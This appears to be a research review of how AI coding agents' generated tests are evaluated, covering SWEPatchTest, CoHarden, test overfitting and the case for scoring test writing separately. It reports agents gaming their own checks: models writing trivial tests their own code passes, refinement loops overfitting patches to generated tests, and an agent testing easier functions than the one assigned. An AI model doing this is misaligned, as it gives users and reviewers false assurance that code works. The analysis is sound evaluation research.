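A fail-to-pass test counts as lax if its rate is 0.202 or higher and as rigorous if it is lower. Because 0.202 is the median, half of the 1,104 fail-to-pass tests are lax by construction, so the even split doesn't show how common lax tests are in general. A misaligned test is defined as one that rejects the reference patch, but the experiment put every test that did not meet the fail-to-pass condition in this group, including any that passed on the old code.

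The classification does not use γ, the number of mutants that the developers' test accepts and the generated test rejects. A test can therefore be far too strict and still count as "rigorous". Ahmed and Shinnar give an example from Jackson, a Java library for reading data. A user complained that a function for reading text sometimes returned nothing and sometimes an empty array for the same empty text, and wasn't sure which was right. The developers' test requires an empty array both times. The test by e-Otter++ requires the same array object both times, so it would reject a patch that creates a new empty array for each call. Both tests also reject a patch that consistently returns nothing, which would have satisfied the user's request for consistency.

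Wu and colleagues describe a newer benchmark, SWEPatchTest, which evaluates each set of tests against many patches, including correct ones that differ from the reference.

### The effect on repair

To find out whether these differences matter in practice, the researchers gave tests generated by four tools to a repair agent, OpenHands with GPT-5-mini. The agent tried to fix each issue with a test as a guide, and the researchers compared the result with the same agent's attempt without a test.

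| Test given to the agent | Number of tests | Resolved without the test | Resolved with the test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

On average, then, half of the tests that met the fail-to-pass condition didn't help the agent. This result doesn't depend much on the cutoff between rigorous and lax tests. With cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.5, rigorous tests added between 5.6 and 8.6 points, while the effect of lax tests ranged from −0.2 to +2.5 points. Rigorous tests helped more than lax ones for all four tools.

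The harm from misaligned tests is less certain. The paper's separate figures for the four tools average to a loss of about 5.5 points instead of 3.6, and one tool's misaligned tests did no harm. The agent made only one attempt per test, so each change is partly due to chance.

A more basic reason for caution about the 8.5-point gain is that the developers' test is used to judge both which generated tests are rigorous and whether the agent has resolved the issue. If that test requires an arbitrary detail, such as an exact wording, a generated test that happens to require the same detail will look rigorous and will help the agent pass. Part of the gain may therefore come from matching such details rather than from better repairs. The experiment can't separate the two, but matching details seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, since many of the mutants leave obvious parts of the bug unfixed.

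### Shared mistakes

Many agents write a fix and a test in the same run and stop when the fix passes the test, even though both may be based on the same misreading of the issue. Developers who write their own tests face the same risk, which is one reason projects have reviewers.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measures the problem on 433 tasks for which the same OpenHands agent wrote both. The fix failed the developers' tests on 166 tasks (38.3%), and the generated test missed the fail-to-pass condition on 120 (27.7%). If the two kinds of error were independent, both would occur on

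**0.383 × 0.277 = 10.6% of tasks**

The fix and the test were both wrong on 86 tasks (19.9%), 1.87 times as many as expected if the errors were independent. The test was wrong 13% of the time when the fix was right and 52% of the time when the fix was wrong.

In the other 80 tasks with a wrong fix, the generated test met the fail-to-pass condition. It would have passed with the reference patch, but it was too lax and also passed with the agent's wrong patch, so the agent stopped too early.

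The factor of 1.87 overstates the effect of writing the two together, because some issues are harder than others. A vague report makes both a wrong fix and a wrong test more likely, even if different people write them. In the paper's other data, the same agent wrote fixes and tests in separate runs, which allows a rough check. On the 397 tasks with usable results, the test missed the condition on 140, the fix failed on about 156, and both went wrong on 84. That is about 1.5 times the number expected if the two failures were independent. On this estimate, more than half of the excess comes from the difficulty of the issues or from tendencies of the model that persist between runs, and the rest comes from writing the fix and the test together.

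In 2024, Mündler and colleagues found no link between reproducing an issue and fixing it. SWE-agent reproduced 44 of the 276 Lite issues and fixed 50. It did both for seven issues, compared with eight expected by chance. The researchers concluded that writing tests and writing fixes are distinct tasks. But an overlap of seven issues is too small to rule out a moderate link, and the newer results suggest that there is one.

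### Hardening the test

The researchers behind *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* also built a method, CoHarden, to make lax tests stricter during a repair. It can't use the reference patch or the developers' test, because neither exists when an agent works on a new issue. Instead it makes mutants of the agent's own fix and compares each new test with an earlier one:

1. The agent writes a test from the issue before it may edit any of the project's code. It aims for the most visible symptom, such as a wrong printed result.
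2. The agent writes a fix and revises the test, so that the test fails without the fix and passes with it.
3. A language model writes up to 12 mutants of the fix, using the same kinds of plausible error as before.
4. The method runs every mutant on the new test and the earlier test, and calculates the share that only the new test accepts.
5. If that share is above 20%, the new test has become laxer. The agent goes back to its original test, keeps the fix and tries again with a list of the mutants that got through.
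6. If the share is 20% or less and the test has really changed, the process stops. Otherwise the agent gets another round, up to a limit of five.

The check in step 5 catches a new test that is laxer than the old one, but a test that is exactly as lax scores zero and passes the check. Any improvement has to come from the agent's response to the feedback.

On the 433 tasks, CoHarden with GPT-5-mini resolved 69.4% of issues, compared with 61.4% for the same agent writing a fix and a test together in the ordinary way. The cost rose from 56 to 84 cents per task. Extra rounds of revision without the mutants reached only 63.8%, so the gain doesn't come just from more attempts. With Claude Opus 4.5, the resolve rate rose from 70.8% to 78.7%. The researchers also removed each part of the method in turn:

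| Version, with GPT-5-mini | Issues resolved | Tests that are fail-to-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint writing | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| Test first, without hardening | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Hardening, without the test first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Test first, then hardening | 69.4% | 78.9% |

Neither part helps much without the other. If the agent's initial fix and test share a misreading, hardening makes the test stricter about the wrong behaviour. A good but loose test still lets wrong fixes pass unless the agent tightens it.

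The version that writes the test first and skips hardening has the highest fail-to-pass rate of the four but the lowest resolve rate, so a benchmark that used only the fail-to-pass condition would rank it first. Hardening lowers the fail-to-pass rate because the reference patch is more likely to fail a stricter test, sometimes over a detail that the issue leaves open.

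## Telling correct patches from incorrect ones with generated tests

Two correct patches can fix the same bug in very different ways. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the database Redis, which lets users run short scripts in the language Lua. Lua sometimes writes a number in scientific notation, but the Redis command HINCRBY accepts only ordinary digits, so the script fails. One correct patch changes how Redis formats numbers that come from Lua. Another instead changes a number-conversion library that Redis includes.

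A test that runs a Lua script and checks the stored number accepts both correct patches, while a test that checks for a call to a particular formatting function may accept only one. If Redis had merged that one, both tests could meet the fail-to-pass condition, but an agent that relied on the second test would reject the other correct patch. A test that is too lax can instead accept incorrect patches. Someone has to run the test on patches other than the reference to find either fault.

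### Tests against faulty code

*TestGenEval* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) gave models a source file from one of 11 Python projects and had them write a full set of tests for it. It scored the tests by mutation testing, which plants faults in the code and counts how many the tests catch. GPT-4o did best, with tests that ran 35.2% of the lines and caught 18.8% of the planted faults. Models had no issue to reproduce, and only tests that passed on the existing code counted. The benchmark therefore treats that code as correct, and can't show whether a model could write a test for a bug that is already there.

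Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, had models write tests from an issue. A set of tests succeeds if it passes with the reference patch and fails with every "bad patch". The team aimed to have three bad patches per task. Most are failed repairs by small models such as Llama 3 8B, so they contain mistakes that a model made. The best test-writing score in any of three programming languages was 25.0%, by DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 68.9% of the Python bugs but wrote successful tests for only 14.6% of the Python tasks.

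Without the bad patches, DeepSeek's score would have been 43.8% instead of 25.0%. This difference overstates how much the bad patches add to the fail-to-pass condition, because the looser score required only that a test pass with the reference patch, which a test that checks nothing would also do.

In a third benchmark, SWE-Mutation, agents write the faulty patches. None of the three includes correct patches other than the reference, so a test that rejects every patch except the reference can get full marks. *R2E-Gym* (2025), a project for training coding agents, had compared generated tests on both correct and incorrect patches. It reports that typically fewer than 20% of the tests could tell the two apart, and that some "toxic" tests favoured the incorrect patches.

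The table uses counts that Lu and colleagues compiled. The reference patches are not included.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Incorrect patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWT-Bench | 1,983 | none | none |
| OmniCode | 396 | 1,109 | none |
| SWE-Mutation | 800 | 2,636 | none |
| SWEPatchTest | 619 | 54,830 | 27,749 |

### How SWEPatchTest works

SWEPatchTest, which a team from Baidu and two universities released in October 2026, evaluates tests on a much larger scale. It starts with 1,144 tasks: the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual, and 113 from DeepSWE, a set of long tasks written for testing agents.

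The team filtered the tasks twice. First, a language model used each task's issue and reference patch to rate the quality of its official test from 0 to 100, checking whether the test was too weak or tied to one way of writing the fix. The team kept tasks that scored at least 80 and reviewed the results by hand. This removed 270 of the Pro tasks (37%), 22 of the Multilingual tasks and three of the DeepSWE tasks.

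Next, the team had several agents write tests for the remaining 849 tasks, and dropped 230 on which the agents consistently met the fail-to-pass condition. The benchmark is therefore deliberately hard. GPT-5.6 Sol meets the condition on 59% of the final 619 tasks. If the 230 easier tasks had stayed in and it had met the condition on all of them, the figure would be about 70%.

The candidate patches come from repair attempts by 23 models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-6 Astra. The team applied each patch and ran the benchmark's official tests. Patches that passed went into the task's pool of correct patches, and the rest went into its pool of incorrect ones. A script then removed patches whose changed lines were nearly the same as another's. If a pool still had more than 128 patches, the script kept 128 that differed from one another as much as possible. The final pools average 45 correct and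 89 incorrect patches per task.

An agent under test sees none of these patches. It gets the issue and the faulty code and writes a set of tests, which the graders run unchanged on the old code, on the reference patch and on every patch in both pools. For one task, let

- **g** = 1 if the tests meet the fail-to-pass condition, and 0 otherwise
- **c** = correct patches accepted / all correct patches in the pool
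- **w** = incorrect patches rejected / all incorrect patches in the pool

A timeout or a crash of the test environment counts as neither an acceptance nor a rejection, but the patch stays in the denominator. The four main scores are averages over the N = 619 tasks:

**gold recognition = (g₁ + … + g_N) / N**

**correct-patch acceptance = (c₁ + … + c_N) / N**

**wrong-patch detection = (w₁ + … + w_N) / N**

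**joint validation = (number of tasks with g = 1, c = 1 and w = 1) / N**

Suppose a task has four correct patches and five incorrect ones, and an agent's tests accept three of the four and reject four of the five. Then c = 3/4 = 0.75 and w = 4/5 = 0.80. Even if the tests also accept the reference patch, the task adds nothing to the joint score, because the tests rejected one correct patch and accepted one incorrect patch. Tests that fail on all code would get w = 1, the best possible, but c = 0 and g = 0.

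Joint validation also depends on how many patches are in the pools. As Wu and colleagues point out, adding patches to a fixed pool can lower the joint rate or leave it alone, but can never raise it. If a set of tests had a 99% chance of judging each patch correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would judge all nine patches in the small example correctly 91% of the time. With 133 patches, about the average in SWEPatchTest, the chance would be

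**0.99¹³³ ≈ 26%**

A test that misses one faulty patch tends to miss others like it, so the joint rate falls less steeply as patches per task increase than it would if mistakes were independent. Even so, a joint rate from this benchmark isn't comparable with one from a benchmark that has three patches per task.

### What the agents' tests got right

The team ran 12 combinations of agent and model. Five of them show how the scores come apart:

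| Model | Gold recognition | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Tasks with every wrong patch rejected | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 50.20% | 88.57% | 47.66% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 62.19% | 83.74% | 34.89% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 66.76% | 85.91% | 32.47% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 40.64% | 80.24% | 49.43% | 5.98% |
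| GLM-5.3 | 38.77% | 53.55% | 85.36% | 37.64% | 3.72% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest joint rate, at only 57 of the 619 tasks. Its tests met the fail-to-pass condition on 367 tasks, which would earn credit under SWT-Bench's rule, but they judged every patch correctly on fewer than one in six of those.

The models' ranking depends on the measure. Claude Opus 5 leads on gold recognition, GPT-5.6 Sol on wrong patches rejected, and Kimi K3 on tasks with every wrong patch rejected. GLM-5.3 beats Kimi K3 on gold recognition and on both patch-level averages but has a lower joint rate.

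Kimi K3's lead is weak evidence that its tests can tell correct patches from incorrect ones. Its tests rejected every wrong patch on 49% of the tasks but met the fail-to-pass condition on only 33%. So on at least 16% of the tasks they rejected the reference patch as well as all the wrong ones, most likely because they fail on almost any code.

The same thing explains part, but not all, of GPT-5.6 Sol's low acceptance of correct patches. Tests that fail with the reference patch will usually fail with other correct patches, and its tests missed the fail-to-pass condition on 41% of tasks. Even if they accepted no correct patches on those tasks, they would have accepted only 85% on the others (50.20/59.29). On those other tasks, then, an average of at least 15% of correct patches failed tests that do reproduce the bug.

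The ranking at the top is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol's leads over Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 are small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for its joint rate runs from 6.95% to 11.47%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 weren't just succeeding on the same easy tasks. They had 25 successes in common, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 32 tasks that Fable 5.1 did not, and Fable 5.1 succeeded on 24 that GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

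Results also vary by source. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate was 16.17% on the Multilingual tasks and 2.73% (three of 110 tasks) on DeepSWE. Its tests on DeepSWE rejected 97% of the wrong patches but accepted only 34% of the correct ones.

A test can be useful without judging 133 patches perfectly, since an agent usually has only a few candidate repairs to choose from. Suppose an agent has produced 100 patches for various issues, 60 of them correct. At the average rates in SWEPatchTest, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would accept about 30 of the correct patches and at most five of the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests accept 76.47% of correct patches and reject 74.12% of wrong ones, so they would accept about 46 correct patches and 10 wrong ones. A company that merges patches without reading them might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, while one that has reviewers might prefer Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8's joint rate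 of 5.49% does not show how many correct and wrong patches its tests would accept.

A filter that removes wrong patches can do more harm than good if it also removes correct ones. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with older repair tools and PATCH-SIM, a filter that compares how much a patch changes the program's behaviour on passing and failing tests. Across ten tools, the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases without filtering, 127 with PATCH-SIM, and 185 with PRISM, a different filter.

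### Labels inherited from the official tests

SWEPatchTest labels a patch correct if it passes the official tests, so it has no independent check on those tests. It puts wrong patches that pass in the correct pool and good patches that fail in the incorrect pool.

One task comes from Caddy, a web server whose default_bind option sets the network addresses it listens on. A user found that Caddy would not start if the option listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test for this issue fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch, but its results do not match the labels of two patches that Lu and colleagues examined.

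The generated test accepts patch 65, which the benchmark labels incorrect. Unlike the official tests, it doesn't check the order of the addresses. The issue doesn't mention order, which probably makes no difference to a server that has to listen on all of the addresses. If so, patch 65 is a good repair, and the benchmark is wrong to label it incorrect and lower GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

The generated test also rejects patch 13, which the benchmark labels correct. It requires an error when default_bind has no addresses, but neither the issue nor the official tests require that. The generated test seems to be wrong, although a Caddy maintainer might say that an empty option should raise an error. Someone has to work out what Caddy is supposed to do, because the labels alone can't settle which test is right.

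The Caddy task had passed the quality filter, which was meant to exclude tests that depend on incidental details. The filter probably removed many bad tests. It rejected 37% of Pro tasks, close to the 35% that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict, although it also screened for weak tests. Nobody has measured how many wrong labels remain, which Wu and colleagues say would require an independently audited subset.

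Wrong labels have little effect on the averages. If 1% of the patches in every pool had the wrong label, acceptance and detection would each change by at most one percentage point. Joint validation is far more sensitive, because even a perfect set of tests would be marked as failing any task with one wrong label. If 1% of labels were wrong and scattered at random, perfect tests would reach a joint rate of only about 26%, by the same calculation as before. Actual errors are probably concentrated in fewer tasks, so the maximum is probably higher. Still, wrong labels may account for some of the gap between 9.21% and 100%, with agents' mistakes accounting for the rest.

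The labels also favour tests that happen to share the official tests' arbitrary details, as the label "rigorous" does in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*. A model that memorised the official tests during training would have the same advantage.

### Training on better tests

Lu and colleagues also used their measures to choose training data. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 1.9 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from agents' repair work. They trained other versions on the same data plus records of agents writing tests. They chose these records by gold recognition alone for one version, and by how well the tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones for two others. None of the training data came from projects in the benchmarks.

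| Test-writing data added | Joint validation | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29% | 67.53% | 55.08% | 46.56% |
| 2 billion tokens, chosen by gold recognition | 2.26% | 69.47% | 62.05% | 48.97% |
| 2 billion tokens, chosen by patch discrimination | 3.23% | 70.24% | 63.02% | 49.18% |
| 4 billion tokens, chosen by patch discrimination | 3.88% | 71.84% | 63.30% | 50.70% |

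The last three columns are resolve rates on the three versions of SWE-bench, averaged over four runs. The largest amount of test-writing data tripled the joint rate, but only from eight tasks to 24. It also raised the resolve rates by 4.3, 8.2 and 4.1 percentage points, and the model needed fewer steps per repair.

Most of the improvement in repair came from adding test-writing data of any kind. With 2 billion tokens of data in both cases, choosing the data by patch discrimination instead of gold recognition added only 0.8 points on Verified, 1.0 on Multilingual and 0.2 on Pro. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. They also had no version with 2 billion extra tokens of repair work, so some of the gain may come from more training alone. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that learning to write tests doesn't hurt repair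 and probably helps, but only weak evidence that patch discrimination is the best way to choose the examples.

### Agents that rely on their own tests

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, ran the TDD-Bench Verified experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, in which many patches passed a generated test but failed the official ones. For each task, a tool called Agentless wrote the patch and another called e-Otter++ wrote the test, both using the same model.

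If a patch failed its generated test, a refinement loop began. In each of up to 15 rounds, the model used the error messages to choose whether to change the patch or the test. The loop stopped as soon as the test failed on the original code and passed on the patched code.

| Model | Stage | Patches that pass the generated test | Of these, patches that fail the official tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
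| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The overall shares rose only a little because the loop added just 22 patches for each model. Most of these patches failed the official tests (14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's). Claude's other eight passed, but the net gain was five resolved tasks, because one of the eight had already passed before refinement and the loop broke two other patches that had passed.

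In django-12308, Django's administration pages displayed a stored value in Python's notation, {'foo': 'bar'}, when the user wanted JSON, {"foo": "bar"}. The generated test checks only that value. The first patch failed it, so the model rewrote the patch to convert the value to JSON directly and show an "empty" marker if the conversion fails. The new patch passes the generated test but fails the official one, which includes a value that can't be converted to JSON and requires the page to display it anyway. The issue as quoted in the study doesn't mention such values, but hiding a user's data behind an "empty" marker still seems wrong.

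The researchers thought the model might overfit less if it couldn't see the test, so they tried telling it only whether the patch had passed. With Claude, 13 of the 18 patches that the loop added failed the official tests. When they also withheld other hints, such as the suspected faulty line, 8 of 14 failed. These numbers are too small to rank the versions, but hiding the test didn't prevent overfitting.

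They also gave the loop the official tests for the requested change, which no agent would have in practice. Some patches passed those tests but broke older features: 13 of 223 with Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 with GPT-4o (11.3%). Even with these tests, Claude's resolve rate rose by only about three percentage points.

Some of the 50 and 58 patches are probably correct, because at least 15% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks have official tests that can reject a correct repair. The study used one refinement loop and models that are now old. As Wu and colleagues note, it doesn't show that every kind of test-guided refinement makes repairs worse, and CoHarden raised resolve rates.

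The way an agent uses its tests matters too. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports that in 17% to 26% of the tasks for which SWE-agent produced a patch, the final patch passed the agent's own reproduction test but failed the official tests. For Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, the figure was 4% to 5%. These are shares of all patched tasks, including those where the agent's own test failed. For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues' figures before refinement would be 11% and 13% if counted over all 449 tasks.

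A newer model still collects a lot of evidence unrelated to the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while repairing 110 issues, then reran each check on the original faulty code and on the reference patch. Of 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% did not show whether the bug was gone. Such checks can still be worth running because they may show that the patch hasn't broken anything else. But in 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its patch with no other kind of passing check.

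Xu and Wu then told the agent whenever a check that had just passed would also have passed on the faulty code. This cut the share of runs that ended without a relevant check by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to think about its evidence, but didn't detectably change the share of issues resolved. Better tests gave the agent better grounds for believing its repair, but many of the repairs it had checked badly may already have been right. An agent can also know that a test is uninformative without knowing how to fix the bug.

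## The argument for scoring test generation and correctness separately

Leaderboards could supplement or replace the resolve rate with other scores. Researchers and companies have tried four alternatives: a separate score for writing tests, a stricter score for correctness, a weighted total, and a profile of separate scores with no total.

### Who wants what

Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro, now scores test writing separately. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) warn that a focus on repairs could produce agents that are excellent "patchers" but poor "engineers". Their benchmark has 90 tasks on writing tests, 124 on answering questions about a codebase and 70 on refactoring (improving the structure of code without changing what it does). They publish a score for each group and an overall score.

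Other researchers would make the repair score itself stricter. Yu and colleagues advise strengthening test suites before anyone trusts a leaderboard, and METR (2026) asked maintainers which patches they would merge. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) proposes grading patches without running tests. Its method generates a list of requirements for each task and judges the patch against them, so two failing patches can get different marks.

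The OpenHands Index averages scores across five categories, including repairs, measured by SWE-bench Verified, and tests, measured by SWT-Bench, as OpenHands explained at its launch. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also combines skills in one score. In the full version of its benchmark, an agent has to set up the software, repair the code and write tests, and each part counts for a third of the score.

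Wu and colleagues do not want the five parts of their profile combined into a total, and they describe the profile as "not a numerical quality score". *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) proposes adding a record of how the agent searched, edited, checked its work and recovered from mistakes.

The argument for separate scores has five premises:

1. One resolve rate mixes several properties.
2. Writing a test that can tell good patches from bad takes a different ability from writing a patch that passes.
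3. The difference matters in use, because agents and developers rely on such tests when they accept patches.
4. Test quality and correctness can be measured validly.
5. Separate scores would change decisions.

### What a single score mixes

A resolve rate depends on how many correct patches an agent writes, how many of its wrong patches pass, and how many of its correct ones fail. Tests can also miss incomplete refactoring. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that every model they tested would pass 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks if the graders only ran tests. When the graders also check whether the agent finished the restructuring, the scores range from 10% to 49%. For example, an agent might move a duplicated function into a shared file but leave the old copies in place. The tests would pass because the program would behave exactly as before.

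One objection to separate scores is that most scores combine several skills. A mathematics exam covers both algebra and geometry, and its total is still useful because students who are good at one are usually good at the other. If repair skill and testing skill are also strongly correlated, a leaderboard that publishes only one of them omits little information.

### Whether repair and testing skills go together

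Guan and colleagues measured code repair and test writing separately on the same 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. In one version of the tasks, the agent only repairs the code, and in another it only writes tests. SWE-Judge, an AI grader, reads and runs each answer, and a task counts as solved if the answer gets full marks on both the reading and the run.

| Model | Repair tasks solved | Test-writing tasks solved |
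|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.7% | 42.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.8% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.5% | 52.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 28.8% | 46.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have nearly equal repair scores (196 and 194), but Sonnet solved 329 test-writing tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 206. Across all six models, the rank correlation between repair and test-writing scores is 0.54. Six models are too few to show how strong the correlation is in general, but a model's repair score doesn't determine its test-writing score.

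SWE-Judge runs on a Claude model, which might be biased towards another Claude model's style. Sonnet's average mark for tests was 9 points higher than GPT-5.4's when the grader ran the tests and 17 points higher when it read them. Human annotators agreed with the grader on 99.5% of 201 test submissions, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Scale AI's benchmark ranks the same two models in the opposite order. GPT-5.4 passed 44.4% of its test-writing tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 31.8%, each in its own company's coding tool. With only 90 tasks, chance could account for some of that difference. The tools and the tasks also differ. Guan and colleagues give the agent an issue and the repaired code, while Scale AI gives it a loosely worded goal and leaves it to find the important edge cases. SWT-Bench differs from both because the agent has to write its test before anyone has fixed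 the bug.

"Test generation" therefore covers several skills, and anyone who adds a leaderboard column for it has to state which one it measures. A score for reproducing bugs may poorly predict how well an agent writes a full set of tests for working code.

Test scores fall when an agent writes the repair and the tests in one session. Sonnet's average drops from 88.4 to 75.0 and GPT-5.4's from 75.4 to 73.7, so Sonnet's lead nearly disappears. Guan and colleagues say that models often write trivial tests that their own code passes, apparently to finish the task sooner. Scores may also fall because the agent no longer has a known good repair to work from, as it did when it wrote only tests. The separate score measures how well an agent writes tests when that is its only job. Someone who wants to evaluate the tests an agent writes alongside a repair should grade those tests, as FrontierCode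 does.

Repair and test failures tend to occur on the same tasks. Most unsuccessful runs of the full SWE-Cycle task failed on both, and earlier experiments with paired fixes and tests also found that errors in the two were linked. Repair and testing can still be different skills, since one model can be much better than another at testing even if both struggle with the same issues.

### Whether better tests lead to better repairs

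The best evidence against the practical importance of test writing comes from *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which examined six models on the 500 Verified tasks using the same minimal scaffold. GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% of the tasks and created a test file in 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 63.4% and created test files in 97.6%.

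The researchers then told two models to write new test files and told two others not to.

| Model | New instruction | Resolved before | Resolved after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

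None of the changes is statistically significant. Kimi K2 Thinking also processed 49% less input text per task without the tests, which saves money. If agents can repair software about as well without writing tests, a buyer who wants repairs has little reason to look at a test score.

But the experiment does not rule out a moderate effect. Both models told not to write tests did slightly worse, and the intervals include a loss of about six points. Each model ran once under each instruction. An agent that writes no test file can still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code.

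Many of the files were also not tests in the usual sense. On the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 resolved, its files contained an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only five assertions. Printing a value helps an agent explore the code, but an assertion can reject a wrong patch without anyone reading the output.

Good tests matter more to a system that, like Agentless, produces many patches and must choose one. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports that Agentless resolved 9.4% to 12.9% more issues when it used extra reproduction tests and a better selection of the project's existing tests. The better selection alone increased the number of resolved issues by 2.4% to 4.1%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the reproduction tests. Guan and colleagues found that removing the test-writing stage from their full task lowered scores for both setting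 up the software and repairing the code.

Developers also keep tests after a repair so that they will notice if a later change brings the bug back, and resolve rates don't measure this benefit. The case for a test score is therefore strongest for teams that want tests as part of the work or use them to choose between patches, and weaker for someone who asks an agent for one patch and then reviews it.

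### Whether a test score would be valid

Simple measures of test quality are easy to satisfy with poor tests. Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026), in *XREPOTEST*, had models write tests for particular functions in projects written in five programming languages. They compared a model that wrote its tests in one go with an agent, running on the same model, that could explore the project and rerun its tests. On the PHP tasks, the agent's tests passed more often:

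| Measure, PHP tasks | Written in one go | Written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that pass | 48.3% | 59.8% |
| Lines of the target function that the tests run | 50.4% | 17.1% |
| Tests that call the target function | 98.9% | 27.6% |

The agent had often tested easier functions instead of the one it was given. One of its tests in another language, Julia, was harder to spot. The target function goes through a list-like collection backwards. The test called a function with the right name but gave it an ordinary collection, so Julia ran the version that goes forwards. The test passed without running any of the target's 13 lines.

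Scale AI guards against this by replacing the code under test with a stub that does nothing and requiring the agent's tests to fail. This catches tests that never run that code. It may miss tests with loose assertions, since a test that only checks for a non-empty answer would also fail on a stub that returns nothing. Graders therefore also check each set of tests against a list of cases it should cover. Models pass the stub check about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they satisfy the mandatory items on the list.

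Developers could also train their models to score well on a published test-generation benchmark without making them better at testing. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues for diverse evaluation because a gain on the benchmark a developer optimised for is not evidence of general improvement. Extra scores make narrow training easier to notice, but developers could optimise for those scores too.

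Scoring tests separately on wrong and correct patches offers some protection against shortcuts. Tests that always fail reject every wrong patch but also every correct one, while tests that check nothing accept them all. To do well on both scores, a model has to write tests that distinguish between correct and wrong patches, at least on the benchmark's tasks. Training for such scores may also help models resolve issues, since the small model trained on test-writing examples in Lu and colleagues' experiment resolved more of them.

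Faulty labels are harder to deal with. SWEPatchTest takes its labels from the official tests, so its scores measure agreement with those tests until someone audits the labels independently. The scores are enough to identify tests that reject nearly everything, but not to rank the leading models.

### Whether a correctness score would be valid

Adding tests can only reduce the number of passes in a fixed set of patches or leave it unchanged, whether the tests are good or bad. A fall in the resolve rate is therefore weak evidence that the stricter test suite measures correctness better. The evaluator also has to show that the new tests still accept correct patches.

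An AI grader can read the code and allow for repairs that differ from the reference. One such grader, SWE-Judge, agreed with people on 95.6% of 113 repairs. It also disagreed with the usual grading script on 93 repairs, and people agreed with SWE-Judge on 88 of these, with the script on two and with neither on three. Across repairs, tests and software set-up, 36% of the disagreements arose because the script was too strict, 27% because it was too lenient and 33% because it could not process the answer. The rest had other causes.

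These figures are encouraging, but SWE-Judge had the reference patch as a guide. When Guan and colleagues removed the patch, the scores it gave from reading the code rose by 18.4 percentage points, apparently because it missed faults that it had detected when it could compare the code with the human solution. Its scores may therefore depend partly on similarity to the reference, which is the problem that a better correctness score is supposed to solve. An error rate of about 4% is also larger than the gap between many leading agents.

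Maintainers know more about what a project needs, but METR's trial showed that their individual verdicts are noisy. Neither method is precise enough to confirm a lead of one or two points, but both can show that one group of agents breaks existing features far more often than another, or that many passing patches would need more work.

### Whether anyone would act on the scores

Separate scores are useful only if people read them. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Journalists and busy executives may well prefer one number to a table.

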